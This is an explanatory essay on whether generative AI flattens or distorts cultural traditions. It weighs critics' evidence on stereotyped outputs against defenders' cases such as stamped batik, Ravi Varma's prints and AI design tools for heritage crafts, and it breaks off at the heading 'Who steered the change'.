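# Does generative AI flatten or distort cultural traditions?

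## Traditional art forms and how a generator imitates them

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new pictures, text, sound or video from a written request. People often ask it for works in old styles: an ink landscape, a woven motif, a festival scene, a folk tale. Critics say the results are shallow or wrong, make cultural output more alike, and weaken the traditions they imitate. Defenders reply that the same tools let more people enjoy, practise and renew a tradition. A third group cares more about who controls the use than about the output. Judging these views requires some understanding of what a traditional art form consists of and what a generator has to work with, which only partly overlap.

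### What makes an art form traditional

A traditional art form is a practice of making that a community hands down, with its own techniques, rules and meanings. Examples include Chinese ink painting and the weaving of ulos, the ceremonial cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. These art forms belong to a wider category, "intangible cultural heritage", which is usually defined using UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003). The Convention defines it as practices, expressions, knowledge and skills, together with the tools, objects and places that belong to them, that a community, a group or sometimes an individual recognises as its own heritage. It lists five domains: oral traditions (including the language that carries them), performing arts, social practices and festivals, knowledge about nature and the universe, and traditional craftsmanship. UNESCO's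 lists held 903 elements in 161 countries after a meeting in Xiamen that closed on 5 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026).

UNESCO's *What is Intangible Cultural Heritage?* (2011), a brochure for general readers, places the importance of this heritage in the knowledge and skill passed from one generation to the next, more than in the finished object. Safeguarding it therefore means keeping that knowledge and skill passing between generations, which is different from producing more songs or cloth. The brochure also states that recognition belongs to the community: "without their recognition, nobody else can decide for them" what their heritage is.

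Both sides of the AI dispute can cite the Convention's description of intangible heritage as "constantly recreated by communities and groups in response to their environment". Change alone therefore does not mean that a tradition is in decline. Mexico's Day of the Dead fuses pre-Hispanic rites with Catholic feasts, and Cambodia's Khmer shadow theatre began as ritual and became an art form. Chinese landscape painting has also become fuller. *A computational study of empty space ratios in Chinese landscape painting*, which covers 933 works from the years 618 to 2011, found that 56.8% of the ancient landscapes consisted mostly of empty space, against 9.4% of the modern ones. Anyone who objects that a generated landscape is too full has to account for this earlier change by human painters. But the Convention's description attributes the recreation to communities and groups, and it leaves open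 whether a change counts when a company's software makes it at a stranger's request.

### A plum branch in ink

One representative work is a flowering plum that Wang Mian, a scholar living under Mongol rule, painted in the fourteenth century in ink on a silk hanging scroll a little over a metre high. The plum blooms in the cold, before other trees. By Wang's time, as the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Fragrant Snow at Broken Bridge* explains, it had become a symbol of purity and endurance in adversity. This makes it a cultural symbol, a motif whose meaning people within a culture share. Wang also wrote a poem on the scroll. Miami University's *Fragrant Snow at Broken Bridge*, a record of the inscription, gives a translation that opens with "a wintry plum tree with branches like white jade" and later mentions a hermit of some three centuries earlier who "has remained true to himself". A reader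 who recognises the reference understands the tree as a comment on character.

Part of this meaning comes from the composition. *InkIdeator* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of a design tool, says the picture conveys perseverance through its single branch, restrained ink tones and balance of painted and blank areas. The brushwork matters as much. Wang drew the blossoms in the delicate manner of academic painters and the branches in the bold strokes of calligraphy. A follower, Peng Xu, brushed his branches so vigorously that he left white streaks in the ink, which represent gnarled bark. The Cleveland Museum of Art's *Ink Plum* describes how Peng then laid a grey wash over the whole surface except the petals, which are white because he left them unpainted.

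Ink painting takes years to learn. *Brushstrokes* (Schardt, 1995), a teachers' guide from the Asian Art Museum in San Francisco, describes the technique. The painter grinds a stick of soot and glue with water on a fine-grained stone. The brush has a stiff core, a ring of shorter hairs that makes a well for the ink, and a long outer coat that closes to a point, so one brush can make both hairlines and broad marks. Each type of stroke has its own brush angle and wrist movement. Painters make fine lines with the tip of an upright brush, while they start the "severed band" stroke with the brush nearly upright, turn it, and finish with it on its side. They took these movements from calligraphy, where they had also learned to balance dense areas against sparse ones. Some of the knowledge was never written down. Most ink makers told their recipes only to their apprentices, and several special inks,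 including a once-popular bluish one, were lost when the people who could make them died.

Such pictures were also used as seasonal decoration in scholars' studios and as gifts. In 1454 Wang Qian painted a plum for a relative who had sent him a poem, and replied with a poem in the same rhyme. The Minneapolis Institute of Art's *Plum Blossom* gives his inscription recording the exchange.

### How the generators work

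An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of pictures, mostly from the web, each paired with the text that appeared beside it, such as a caption, title or product name. Training a diffusion model, the most familiar design, means repeating one small exercise a very large number of times.

1. A program takes a picture and mixes in random speckle, called noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything of the picture is left.
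2. The model, a network of adjustable numbers that may run into the billions, receives the noisy picture and the caption and outputs an estimate of the noise.
3. The program compares the estimate with the noise that it really added, and shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

In symbols, if *x* is the picture, *ε* the noise and *c* the caption, the model receives *c* and the mixture *ax* + *bε*, where *a* and *b* set the strength of the noise. Training lowers the average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖², the squared distance between the true noise and the model's estimate *ε̂*. The calculation uses nothing else, so the model cannot learn a fact about plum painting that affects neither the pixels nor the caption.

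To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The model estimates how much of the image is noise, treating the user's prompt as the picture's caption. The system removes some of that noise, and the two steps repeat until a picture remains. Different starting noise produces a different picture. Commercial products add features such as guidance, which pushes the image harder towards the prompt, and prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. Some newer systems build a picture piece by piece instead of using diffusion, but they also learn from pictures paired with text.

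A text generator works more simply. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the original text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings, so that it responds usefully to requests. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "in Chinese painting the plum blossom stands for", tokens such as "perseverance" and "purity" will have high probability, because many writers have finished the sentence that way.

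### What leaves a trace in the data

The look of a tradition is the part that is recorded best. Photographs of ink paintings of plum blossoms are plentiful online, and they show the slant of the branch, the range of greys and how much of the surface is left bare. Some visual detail is still lost, since a small image file of a metre-high scroll shows little of the silk.

People have written a good deal about the plum as a symbol, so a text generator has material on its meaning, but much less material connects that meaning to the pictures. Wu and colleagues observe that Chinese paintings online normally come with a title, an author and a basic description, but no detailed account of which symbols they contain and how these work together. A caption such as "ink plum, fourteenth century" connects the shape of the branch to the words "ink plum" but not to the idea of endurance under foreign rule.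 *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) goes further, arguing that key aspects of culture cannot be represented at all without what anthropologists call thick description, an account of an act together with the context that gives it its sense.

The process of making a painting leaves much less evidence. Peng Xu's petals are white because he kept the wash off them, whereas an image generator computes a value for every point, including the blank ones. In the finished file the two whites can be identical. A trained viewer can tell some of how a painting was made from a good photograph, such as where a stroke began or how wet the brush was, and video of painters at work shows more. The pressure of the hand and the teacher's corrections are harder to film. *From Craft Practice to Aesthetic Cognition Transmission* (2026), a proposal for AI-based teaching of heritage crafts, makes a stronger claim based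 on research into expertise. It argues that explicit instruction alone cannot fully capture much of what separates experts from novices, in which case adding more captions would not supply what is missing.

The setting of a work is usually lost too. Wang Qian's plum painting is unusual because its inscription records the occasion, but the branch itself would look the same if he had painted it for sale. *GatheringSense* (2026), a study of Chinese scholars' gatherings, finds that most AI work on heritage produces static images and leaves out the social and ritual side of such events. Text collections likewise preserve a folk tale without its teller, its audience or the night on which it was proper to tell it.

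Traditional art forms can also have rules about who may make, see or know a thing. The Convention calls on states to widen access to heritage while respecting "customary practices governing access to specific aspects of such heritage". The ink makers' secrecy was one such custom. Ink painting also had rules of rank. The critic Dong Qichang, born in 1555, drew a hard line between scholar-painters and professionals and favoured the scholars, which embittered at least one gifted painter with professional training. This status depended on who the painter was as well as on the brushwork. A photograph of a restricted object does not show the restriction unless somebody has written it into the caption.

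How much these gaps matter depends on what one thinks a tradition is for. Someone who wants an attractive plum branch for a calendar may reasonably argue that a printed reproduction isn't painted by hand either, and that nobody considers it a threat to the tradition. Under UNESCO's definition, though, the gaps are in the very parts that make the painting heritage. A system could reproduce the painting's look perfectly without passing on any of the skill.

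### Three charges that need different evidence

The critics' complaint combines at least three charges. The first is inaccurate or superficial depiction. A generated plum may have the wrong colours, or look right but fail to convey its meaning. Researchers test this by comparing outputs with the judgement of tradition-holders, the people who practise the tradition or belong to its community. The second is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of works across many makers. No single picture can prove or disprove this, so the test needs sets of works and usually a measure of collective diversity, such as the average distance between pairs. The third is dilution, the loss of a tradition's artistic, educational or economic value as shallow imitations multiply. Testing this requires evidence of how the practice's sales, pupils and standing change over time.

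Generated images can misrepresent a tradition without making it more uniform or harming its practitioners. An eminent Chinese painter whom Wu and colleagues interviewed found the colour scheme of a generated image "too vivid" for an art that prizes subtlety. A hundred such images could all get the art wrong, each garish in a different way, and they would harm no painter if the only people who saw them were never going to buy a scroll or take a lesson.

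Works can also grow more alike without anyone making an error. Wang Mian's plums became the main model for plum painters of the Ming and Qing dynasties, a span of more than five hundred years, and Peng Xu's branches follow Wang's manner closely. Any convergence among these painters came from skilled work that their own tradition admired. Copying a master was part of how painters learned, so similarity alone does not show that their work got worse.

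Finally, a tradition can be lost without being misrepresented or made uniform. Barkcloth making in Uganda is older than weaving. When Arab caravan traders brought cotton in the nineteenth century, barkcloth production slowed and the cloth's cultural and spiritual functions shrank, until a revival in recent decades. Cotton was a substitute for barkcloth, not an imitation of it, but AI imitations could displace a tradition in a similar way. Suppose a generator produced varied ink-plum images that no connoisseur could fault, and buyers chose them over painted scrolls. The images would be shallow only in having no practice behind them, but painters would still lose income, and fewer students would see a reason to learn ink painting.

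### Flattening and stereotyping

Flattening and stereotyping, two terms that recur in this debate, are faults of depiction that show up only across many images. Flattening reduces a culture to a narrow set of features, whatever the subject. Stereotyping is flattening in which those features are familiar clichés about the group. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes flattening as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping.

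Their examples come from the words that commercial systems add to users' requests. For Finland, the systems kept adding "snow" and "birch", even when the request concerned advertising, politics or family life. For Mexico, they typically added words such as "sombrero" and "cactus". Finland does have snow, so a reviewer who checked one picture at a time might approve them all. The fault is that the snow appears regardless of subject, in an advertising agency as well as in a forest. Local details, however distinctive, do not flatten a culture when they are varied and appear only where the subject calls for them.

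A generator can flatten a tradition without stereotyping it. If every request for a Chinese painting, whatever the subject or period, produced the same pale wash and the same branch entering from the left, the generator would have reduced the tradition to two features, neither of which is a cliché about China. Counting repeated features would reveal the narrowness, but judging whether they are stereotypes requires someone who knows what people commonly say about the group.

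## The view that generators flatten and distort traditions

Critics who say that generators flatten a tradition usually mean that the tradition itself becomes poorer, not just that some pictures come out wrong. They describe a chain of causes that begins with the people who photographed and described the tradition. Few of them set out the whole chain, so the account below combines their separate works.

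1. The record from which a model learns is uneven, and outsiders made much of what it holds about many traditions.
2. A model returns what is most typical in that record.
3. Most viewers cannot see what is wrong or missing in the result.
4. The results circulate so widely that they become the reference for the next viewer and the next maker.
5. So the tradition narrows.

Much of this is older than AI. The literary scholar Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that European writing about "the Orient" owed more to Europe, and to earlier European books, than to the places it described. He called Orientalism "a system for citing works and authors". Edward Lane's book on the customs of modern Egyptians had such authority that the French writer Nerval copied passages from it word for word to describe village scenes in Syria. Said thought film and television had since forced information into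 "more and more standardized molds". Critics of generators see the same habit on a far larger scale, with borrowing that is harder to trace than Nerval's because a generated picture carries no citations and a scholar can't simply compare it with its source.

In *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) brought a related worry into AI research. They use "cultural incongruency" to mean a clash between the assumptions that developers and data build into a system and the norms of its users. They argue that one resulting harm is cultural erasure, the loss of a people's knowledge, history or identity through omission, trivialisation or simplification. Their example is a model that draws a mosque when asked for a symbol of Islam. The picture may be accurate, but it leaves out the political, historical and artistic sides of Islam. This is a position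 paper without data, so it mainly gives critics terminology.

### Who made the record

Ania Malinowska's essay *AI Assimilationism*, in Disegno's *Homogenised Heritage*, documents this unevenness with UNESCO figures from 2020. Only 5% of museums in Africa and in small island developing states had an online presence, and ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages were enough to read 77% of websites. These figures describe the web and not any model's training set, but developers get most of their training material from the web.

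It is harder to show that outsiders made the record. Arora, Magee and Munn (2024) state in *(Re)framing built heritage through the machinic gaze* that training sets contain more pictures of heritage sites by tourists than by experts, but they give no count. The outsiders' share presumably varies by tradition, since Chinese museums and painters photograph a great many ink paintings themselves. A Pakistani participant in a 2023 study of South Asian images also pointed to the enormous variety of visual styles that people in the region had already put on TikTok. If that is right, part of the complaint should be about what developers collect and how captions describe it, rather than what exists online.

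At least one system shows traces of the old colonial record. For *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) gave the image generator Midjourney 100 photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions where Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people. Nearly all the photographs dated from the 1880s to the 1930s. The researchers had Midjourney caption each photograph 20 times and coded the 2,000 captions for five harms, several of which could occur in one caption. Cultural erasure appeared in 54.5% of captions, essentialism (the reduction of a culture to a few fixed traits) in 41.6%, othering in 28.4%, infantilisation in 26.8% and dehumanisation in 11.1%. Some captions mentioned loincloths that nobody in the photograph was wearing. Another described a 1958 picture of a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl behind a fence as a scene of inclusivity. The researchers call this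 the colonial gaze, a view of colonised people from the coloniser's standpoint that demeans, exaggerates and erases.

The percentages need careful handling because colonisers had staged these scenes and the study has no comparison set of ordinary photographs. The coding is also demanding, since a caption that called a garment "traditional" could count as essentialism, while one that called it Western could count as erasure. And the study tests how a system describes old pictures, not how it makes new ones. Even so, the photographs did not require the system to write "savages", a word that came from what it had learned.

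### The pull of the typical

Training rewards an image generator for fitting most of the pictures that share a caption, so common features tend to crowd out rare ones. Much of the critics' evidence on what this does to a culture comes from *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. About three-quarters were academics or worked in museums, the arts and similar fields. Each joined two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts, which the researchers used to build a set of 120. The researchers ran each prompt on two of four image generators, kept the first two pictures from each, and showed every participant the results of four or five prompts.

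Some subjects did not appear at all. "Heer Ranjha" is a folk tale about two lovers from rural Punjab, but the pictures contained no woman, only a man whom one participant described as a stereotypical north Indian monarch. Other pictures defaulted to the culture of a more powerful country. A "house of worship" was an American-looking church, a "South Asian family" wore what Pakistanis and Bangladeshis recognised as Indian clothes, and pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day carried Hindi text instead of Bengali. Other pictures were clichéd. One participant would have liked to see Peshawar's frescoes and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws".

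The participants' account complicates Said's picture of a West looking at an East, because the outsider may live in the same country. They saw India standing in for South Asia, and the upper-caste Hindu north standing in for India. A prompt for Indian cultural dancers produced mainly upper-caste forms, and a family of Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, was shown celebrating the festival of Diwali in an upper-caste way.

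These findings concern older models. Qadri and colleagues point out that four pictures per prompt cannot show how often a failure occurs. Their English-speaking participants probably came largely from the urban upper classes. Larger tests would be needed to establish how accurate newer systems are. Still, the kind of default described in their study did not disappear quickly. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants noted that requests for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs.

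*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that generators frequently showed people doing common activities in traditional or impractical clothes, and that this varied with the region and income group of the country named. Impractical clothes are not typical of everyday life anywhere, but they may well be typical of pictures whose captions mention a nationality, because people seldom mention it when nothing in the picture shows it. A model can then exaggerate what its training data emphasises. In *The elephant in the room* (2024), Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues report that Midjourney drew an elephant as the doctor when they asked it for doctors helping children in Africa.

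Output can also drift towards a product's house style. Malinowska asked generators for Łowicz cut-outs, a Polish folk art in coloured paper, and found pastel tones and a glossy finish where the originals have bold primary colours. She calls the general process AI assimilationism, in which local styles gain visibility only after a system has reshaped them to fit dominant, largely American norms. Her evidence is a handful of examples, but Arora and colleagues saw something similar in Midjourney's images of the old city of Sana'a in Yemen. The colours were more lurid than in UNESCO's photograph, and the researchers attribute this partly to the company's tuning for striking contrast. But Stable Diffusion, another generator, gave them muted pictures of the royal tombs at Kasubi in Uganda, one close to a nineteenth-century archaeological survey photograph. So generators can return to more than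 one "typical" style, and premise 2 does not predict which one a generator will produce.

It is also not settled which cultures generators favour. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) compared 396 images across 12 countries, 11 concepts and three generators, and concluded that the old division between West and East had given way to one centred on the English language. That would explain why a Polish folk art and a Pakistani city attract the same complaint. But 396 images allow only one for each combination of country, concept and generator, which is weak evidence of a pattern.

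### Viewers and circulation

Malinowska grants that the Łowicz pictures "may appear accurate or even beautiful", but she sees this as part of the problem, because a plausible picture gives people who don't know the tradition no reason to look further. The captions she describes also contain mistakes that few people outside Silesia would notice. She reports that a request for a woman's festive dress from the Zabrze region of Silesia in the 1920s typically produces a caption about southern Polish or German dress from the turn of the century. In the milder example she prints, ChatGPT's caption describes a pastoral scene in traditional Silesian attire, which keeps the region but omits the town and the decade.

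The participants in the 2023 study also doubted that outsiders could spot such errors, and the differences between their own responses support this. Participants from an oppressed caste described the demeaning clichés about Dalits in depth, while others did not. The Indian groups had less to say about how Indian the "South Asian" pictures looked. However, Qadri and colleagues did not show the pictures to actual outsiders, so premise 3 is still an extrapolation, and there is some evidence against it as a general rule. Culture Unbound's *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (2026) includes a study of TikTok comments on AI-generated reconstructions of Indonesian historical figures and sites. Accuracy was one of the three main themes, and commenters drew on both academic references and local traditions. Audiences that know a culture therefore check the pictures at least some of the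 time, so the premise is more plausible for audiences unfamiliar with it.

An experiment by Arora and colleagues offers a small-scale example of what premise 4 predicts. They took UNESCO's photographs of five heritage sites, had software describe each one, and fed the descriptions to three image generators. For comparison, they also fed in UNESCO's written accounts of the sites, for a total of 120 images. The captioning software described the great earthen mosque of Djenné, in Mali, as "a large sand castle with people walking in front of it". Most of the images generated from this caption showed something like a Disney castle, with tourists in place of the townspeople. The generators had followed their instructions, and so reproduced the captioning software's mistake. The researchers had removed other labels from the descriptions by hand, but they left this caption in place. They are only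 partly critical of such distortions, which they value for exposing the habits of the tourists and experts whose pictures the models learned from.

The editors of Culture Unbound say synthetic images now circulate on social media and search engines on an unprecedented scale. Malinowska describes a loop in which systems promote what is already popular, making less familiar forms increasingly hard to find. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that an erasure in one model can pass to others built on it. None of these works measures whether viewers or makers adopt the images as their reference. Alenichev and colleagues claim that biased captions reshape public understanding of history when schools and museums use them, but their study tested no pupils or visitors.

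### Where fact ends and judgement begins

The first, second and fourth premises are factual claims that better data could confirm or overturn. The third is only partly factual, because calling something "wrong or missing" presupposes a standard. Such a standard is hard to supply for critics who follow the cultural theorist Stuart Hall. Qadri and colleagues, who draw on such work, hold that there are no "true" representations, only ones that particular people make from particular positions. If so, it is unclear what a generator distorts.

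Their participants' workable answer was to judge accuracy where a subject has a recognised form or essential parts, such as Lahore's Badshahi Mosque or the equipment for a game of cricket. For "a South Asian family", they accepted that no single picture could be correct, but objected that generators kept using the same few people's version to represent everyone. An accuracy score can't settle that objection because it is about power.

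Whether a narrow but accurate set of pictures wrongs anybody is a question of value. Malinowska borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that recognition is "a vital human need". Anyone who accepts this will think that a Bangladeshi who keeps seeing her country drawn as India has a grievance, even if no Bangladeshi weaver loses a sale, but someone who regards generated pictures as decoration will not. Calling the narrowing of a tradition a loss also requires judging that the variety was worth keeping. Defenders reply that traditions have always dropped some forms and taken up others.

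### If practitioners ignore the pictures

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises concern only pictures and the people who look at them. A tradition, on UNESCO's account, is knowledge and skill that a community passes on. Someone who makes kalamkari, an Indian style of decorated cotton, and has never opened an image generator will make the same cloth tomorrow as today. The argument needs a further premise about how outsiders' images affect the practice, and the critics suggest they do so through patronage, pupils and self-image.

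An Indian participant in the 2023 study raised the argument about patronage while reflecting on the models' failure to produce a kalamkari-style print. The participant argued that the easier it became to find mass-produced versions of traditional work, the more this would silence practitioners who already lack a voice and push them into obscurity. This is a charge of dilution, and it doesn't depend on the output being typical or its errors going unnoticed. For the loss of customers to narrow a tradition, buyers must also come to prefer the typical version. This is roughly Malinowska's "ghetto effect", in which a minority culture circulates widely but only in a narrow form that sells. If buyers have learned to expect pastel cut-outs, a Łowicz artist who depends on those buyers has a reason to make them.

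A Bangladeshi participant feared that young people growing up abroad would lose their cultural identity, because they are less attuned to the differences that AI-generated pictures blur. These young people might otherwise learn a craft or a dance from relatives, and they have fewer chances than a child in Dhaka to see these traditions in person and correct the impression the pictures give.

The most fundamental argument is about self-image, and it is that practitioners cannot simply ignore how others see them. Said warned formerly colonised peoples of the "dangers and temptations" of applying the outsider's structure to themselves. A Pakistani participant made the same point about AI, saying that without empowering images in new media, "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". On this view, a generator can affect practitioners who never use it, if neighbours, children and officials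 have absorbed its version of the craft.

These are forecasts, though, and the works that make them give no figures for lost commissions or empty classrooms. The forecasts also imply that some traditions are more exposed than others. A weaver who sells ceremonial cloth to families who know how it should look has some protection, because those buyers will refuse a wrong pattern, while one who sells online to strangers has much less. If the critics are right, the damage should appear first in traditions with distant buyers and scattered learners.

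## The view that generators widen access and renew traditions

Defenders also consider distant buyers and scattered learners, but as people who would otherwise get little or nothing from the tradition. A child of Bangladeshi parents abroad may have no relative nearby who can teach her a dance, and most people who admire ink plum paintings will never buy one or spend years learning to paint one. Defenders argue that generators reduce the skill, time and money people need to enjoy a tradition or make something in it. They also argue that traditions survive by changing, and that critics condemned earlier copying technologies too. Finally, they argue that contact between cultures may make societies more alike but gives each person more to choose from.

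### Skill, time and money

In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, the artist Yavuz (2026) argues that AI is the latest in a long line of artists' tools that began with the brush. The Pope had written that art differs in kind from what a machine calculates from millions of other people's images. Yavuz replies that artists decide how far to control their tools, and that plenty of people use AI with care and even mastery. He admits that AI can also substitute for skill. The access argument counts this as a benefit, because someone who can't paint at all can still have a picture of a plum branch. This argument is hard to combine with Yavuz's defence, which values the skilled use of AI.

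Sometimes the obstacle is just difficult writing. Historic England, a public body that advises on the country's old buildings and places, has published more than 270 guidance documents, many of them hard going for a homeowner. In *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), Witte, Lee and colleagues describe HAZEL, a chatbot that they built to help make such guidance easier to read. They and volunteers at Historic England rewrote 150 excerpts by hand, then used most of these to fine-tune GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old when they published. Their main measure was the Flesch reading ease score, on which higher means easier:

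score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The target Flesch score was 50. Unedited guidance averaged 30.6, text that ChatGPT had edited or written averaged 31.6, and HAZEL's text averaged 37.2, about a third of the way from the unedited average to the target. A copyeditor who gave 25 samples marks out of five found HAZEL's slightly more readable than ChatGPT's (4.07 against 3.89) but less clear (3.73 against 4.0). Witte and colleagues also call HAZEL more consistent, but the figures behind this can't be right. HAZEL's mean and median Flesch scores differ by 1.17, and a mean and median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, which is reported as 0.93.

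No member of the public read the results, and the formula cannot detect when a shortened sentence has lost an important detail. A current model would probably do better. Even so, making heritage easier to read about is different from helping people take part in it.

A project on Chinese lacquerware comes closer to that. Artisans make lacquerware from the sap of the lacquer tree, in a process that can include woodworking, carving, inlay and painting. The work is slow and expensive, and fewer skilled people remain to do it. *LacAIDes* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for designing lacquer patterns that double as electric circuits, so that a decorated plate can, for example, respond to pressure. The user types a theme such as "harmony". A language model suggests motifs, such as a lotus, and turns the chosen one into prompts. An image generator, fine-tuned on 946 lacquer patterns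 vetted by three experienced artisans, draws the design. Finally, software converts the lines into a circuit, checks that it will work and exports a file for a laser cutter.

The researchers tested the tool in a month-long workshop, where participants also completed the whole traditional process under an expert craftsman. Of the 34 people recruited, 14 finished (three artisans and eleven students). They rated the tool 77.9 out of 100 for usability and 81.4 for creative support. The study had no comparison tool, and the 20 people who dropped out might have given lower scores, although some may have left for other reasons, such as skin allergies to lacquer. The questions on how easy the tool was to learn averaged only 50.9. All three artisans, who already knew the craft, sometimes struggled to explain to the system what they wanted, so the tool was not equally accessible to everyone.

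The artisans saw advantages. One said they used to try designs directly on the lacquer, where they could not keep revising, and that the tool let them preview a pattern first. Another hoped that interactive pieces would attract younger customers. But one artisan wondered whether AI would replace the craftsman's contribution, because pattern design matters a great deal in the traditional workflow and "we artisans have to devote a lot in the process". Another found that some outputs fell short of the real culture despite the fine-tuning. A participant complained that the patterns sometimes had a fixed style.

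The artisan's worry leads to the main objection, that access to a tradition's look doesn't give people access to its practice. In the lacquer workshop, for example, students learned to lacquer from a craftsman over a month, but the tool did the designing, one of the parts of the work that the artisan valued.

Defenders have two replies. A tradition needs listeners, wearers and buyers as well as makers, and a concertgoer doesn't have to play the violin. A tool can also remove one obstacle and leave the rest of the craft to be done by hand, as the lacquering was. The first reply is convincing as far as enjoyment goes. The second depends on which step the tool takes over and whether newcomers continue afterwards. Li and colleagues ended their study with the workshop, so it doesn't show whether any students made a second piece.

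### Old traditions and recent ones

The argument from change starts from the fact that many traditions are recent. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects essays on such traditions. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that an English ironmaster devised the short kilt in the eighteenth century and that the system of clan tartans came even later. If a garment can become a national emblem that quickly, newness alone is a poor reason to reject an AI-generated variant of an old form.

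However, the book supports defenders of generators less than its title suggests. Hobsbawm distinguishes invented traditions, which are presented as having a fixed past, from living custom, which adapts to people's needs. Ranger describes how colonial officials in Africa turned flexible customs into rigid rules and mistook the result for ancient practice. A generator that returns the same version of a festival every time is more like those officials' rules than a living custom.

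Mughal miniatures, small and detailed pictures painted for India's Mughal court, were a mixture from early on. Persian masters worked alongside Indian painters, and both borrowed from European engravings. Beyond Bias, a project that the software company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut in India launched in March 2025, has added to the mixture. It held nine workshops with more than 200 participants, as Prasad, Singh and Simmons report in *Beyond Bias* (2026). When participants asked ordinary generators for a Mughal miniature, they often got a generic royal court with a symmetrical palace and decorative clothes. They then assembled their own sets of images and used them to fine-tune a model. The results included miniature-style pictures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles.

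Defenders see this as a tradition renewing itself, because people who know the culture used an inherited style for something that concerns them now. Prasad and colleagues count more than 1,600 generation runs, but they did not measure whether the fine-tuned pictures were better, and they don't report whether any miniature painter took part or judged the results. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the tools. Participants repeatedly said that an output could match the style but miss the social, political and historical meaning of the practice.

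### Stamped batik

The history of Javanese batik is a fuller test because it spans more than a century and a half. Batik makers draw a pattern on cloth in hot wax and then dye the cloth, and the waxed parts keep their earlier colour. The traditional tool is the canting, a small copper wax container with a spout. *Canting*, an entry on Singapore's heritage website Roots, describes drawing with it as almost exclusively women's work.

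In the early nineteenth century, European factories began to print imitation batik for the Javanese market. Nabholz-Kartaschoff (2019), in *Original or Imitation?*, describes how mills in the Swiss canton of Glarus began printing it too after a merchant's son travelled to Java in 1840 to study demand. Their designers struggled to copy the fine veins left by cracked wax. One Glarus sample replaced a stylised wing, the symbol of the mythical bird Garuda, with a realistic bird. Today's critics of generators would recognise this mistake, because the subject is roughly right but the symbol is lost.

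Around 1850 Javanese producers sped up their work by soldering copper strips and pins into a stamp, called a cap, and using it to print the wax onto the cloth. Waxing a fine hip cloth by hand took twelve to fifteen days, but a workshop with stamps could finish up to twenty pieces a day. Things That Talk's *"Getjapt" with wax*, a short history of a stamped cloth, explains that stamped batik could compete with the European imitations, while hand-drawn batik could not. In *Textile Reorientations*, a chapter on Java's cotton trade, Hall finds that stamped batik beat the industrial imports and that its success also revived the fine hand-drawn work of the court workshops. If he is right, mechanical copying helped the most skilled form of the craft.

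There were losses too. Men took over the stamping, and working conditions were terrible. Dutch officials complained in vain of low wages, sexual assaults on young women and long hours in rooms full of wax smoke. Regional styles blended as the workshops grew. Hall counts rural women's extra time to grow cash crops as a gain, but the colonial government was then forcing many villages to grow crops for export, so the women may not have experienced it as freedom. The stamp also did not protect hand-drawing indefinitely. Hand-drawn batik is now far less common, according to the Australian Museum's *The Batik Process*, though Nabholz-Kartaschoff finds that well-off customers still want it. Cheap factory cloth has destroyed much of the demand for everyday batik.

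Batik supports the claim that a craft can survive by mechanising. It is weaker evidence that alarm about copying is usually mistaken, because Nabholz-Kartaschoff records no complaints at the time that the stamp debased the art. Her history also shows that an imitation can become established elsewhere. A mill in Glarus, Switzerland, was still selling a "Javanese wing pattern" in West Africa around 1970, and West Africans have long made wax prints a dress tradition of their own.

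### Ravi Varma's gods

The work of Raja Ravi Varma (1848–1906), an Indian painter who depicted Hindu gods and heroes in European-style oils, has drawn many complaints of debasement. In 1894 he and his brother opened a press in Bombay to sell colour prints of his paintings. Its steam-driven German machines could make up to 800 impressions an hour, according to ThePrint's *How Raja Ravi Varma Press revolutionised printing in modern India*.

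Varma's prints made worship more accessible, which mattered because temples often excluded people of lower castes. In Travancore, his home state, this exclusion lasted until a proclamation in 1936, according to Open's *Raja Ravi Varma*. A family that could not enter a temple could now hang a print of the goddess Lakshmi at home and worship in front of it. The Museum of Art & Photography concludes in an online exhibition that the prints challenged ideas about who could own art and about "the privilege of faith". Varma also depicted legends that had few or no earlier pictures.

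After Ravi Varma's death, the art teacher E. B. Havell and the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy dismissed his works as extravagant and theatrical, according to The Caravan's *The Enduring Myth of Ravi Varma* (2010), and others accused him of corrupting high art. They objected largely to his European realism, more than to the printing press. Still, prints brought that style to millions of homes, and artists today restage Varma's images as classics. Defenders can fairly say that work once seen as debased later became heritage.

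But the same story includes a clear case of homogenisation. Before Varma, the goddess Saraswati usually rode a swan. He gave her a peacock, which spread as other publishers copied him. The Museum of Art & Photography says that his images erased earlier representations of the gods from public memory. ThePrint treats the same effect as an achievement, crediting the press with creating an iconography for the whole of India. After Varma sold most of the business to his German technician in 1901, the quality of the prints fell steeply and fakes carrying his signature multiplied, but the public kept buying.

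### Who steered the change

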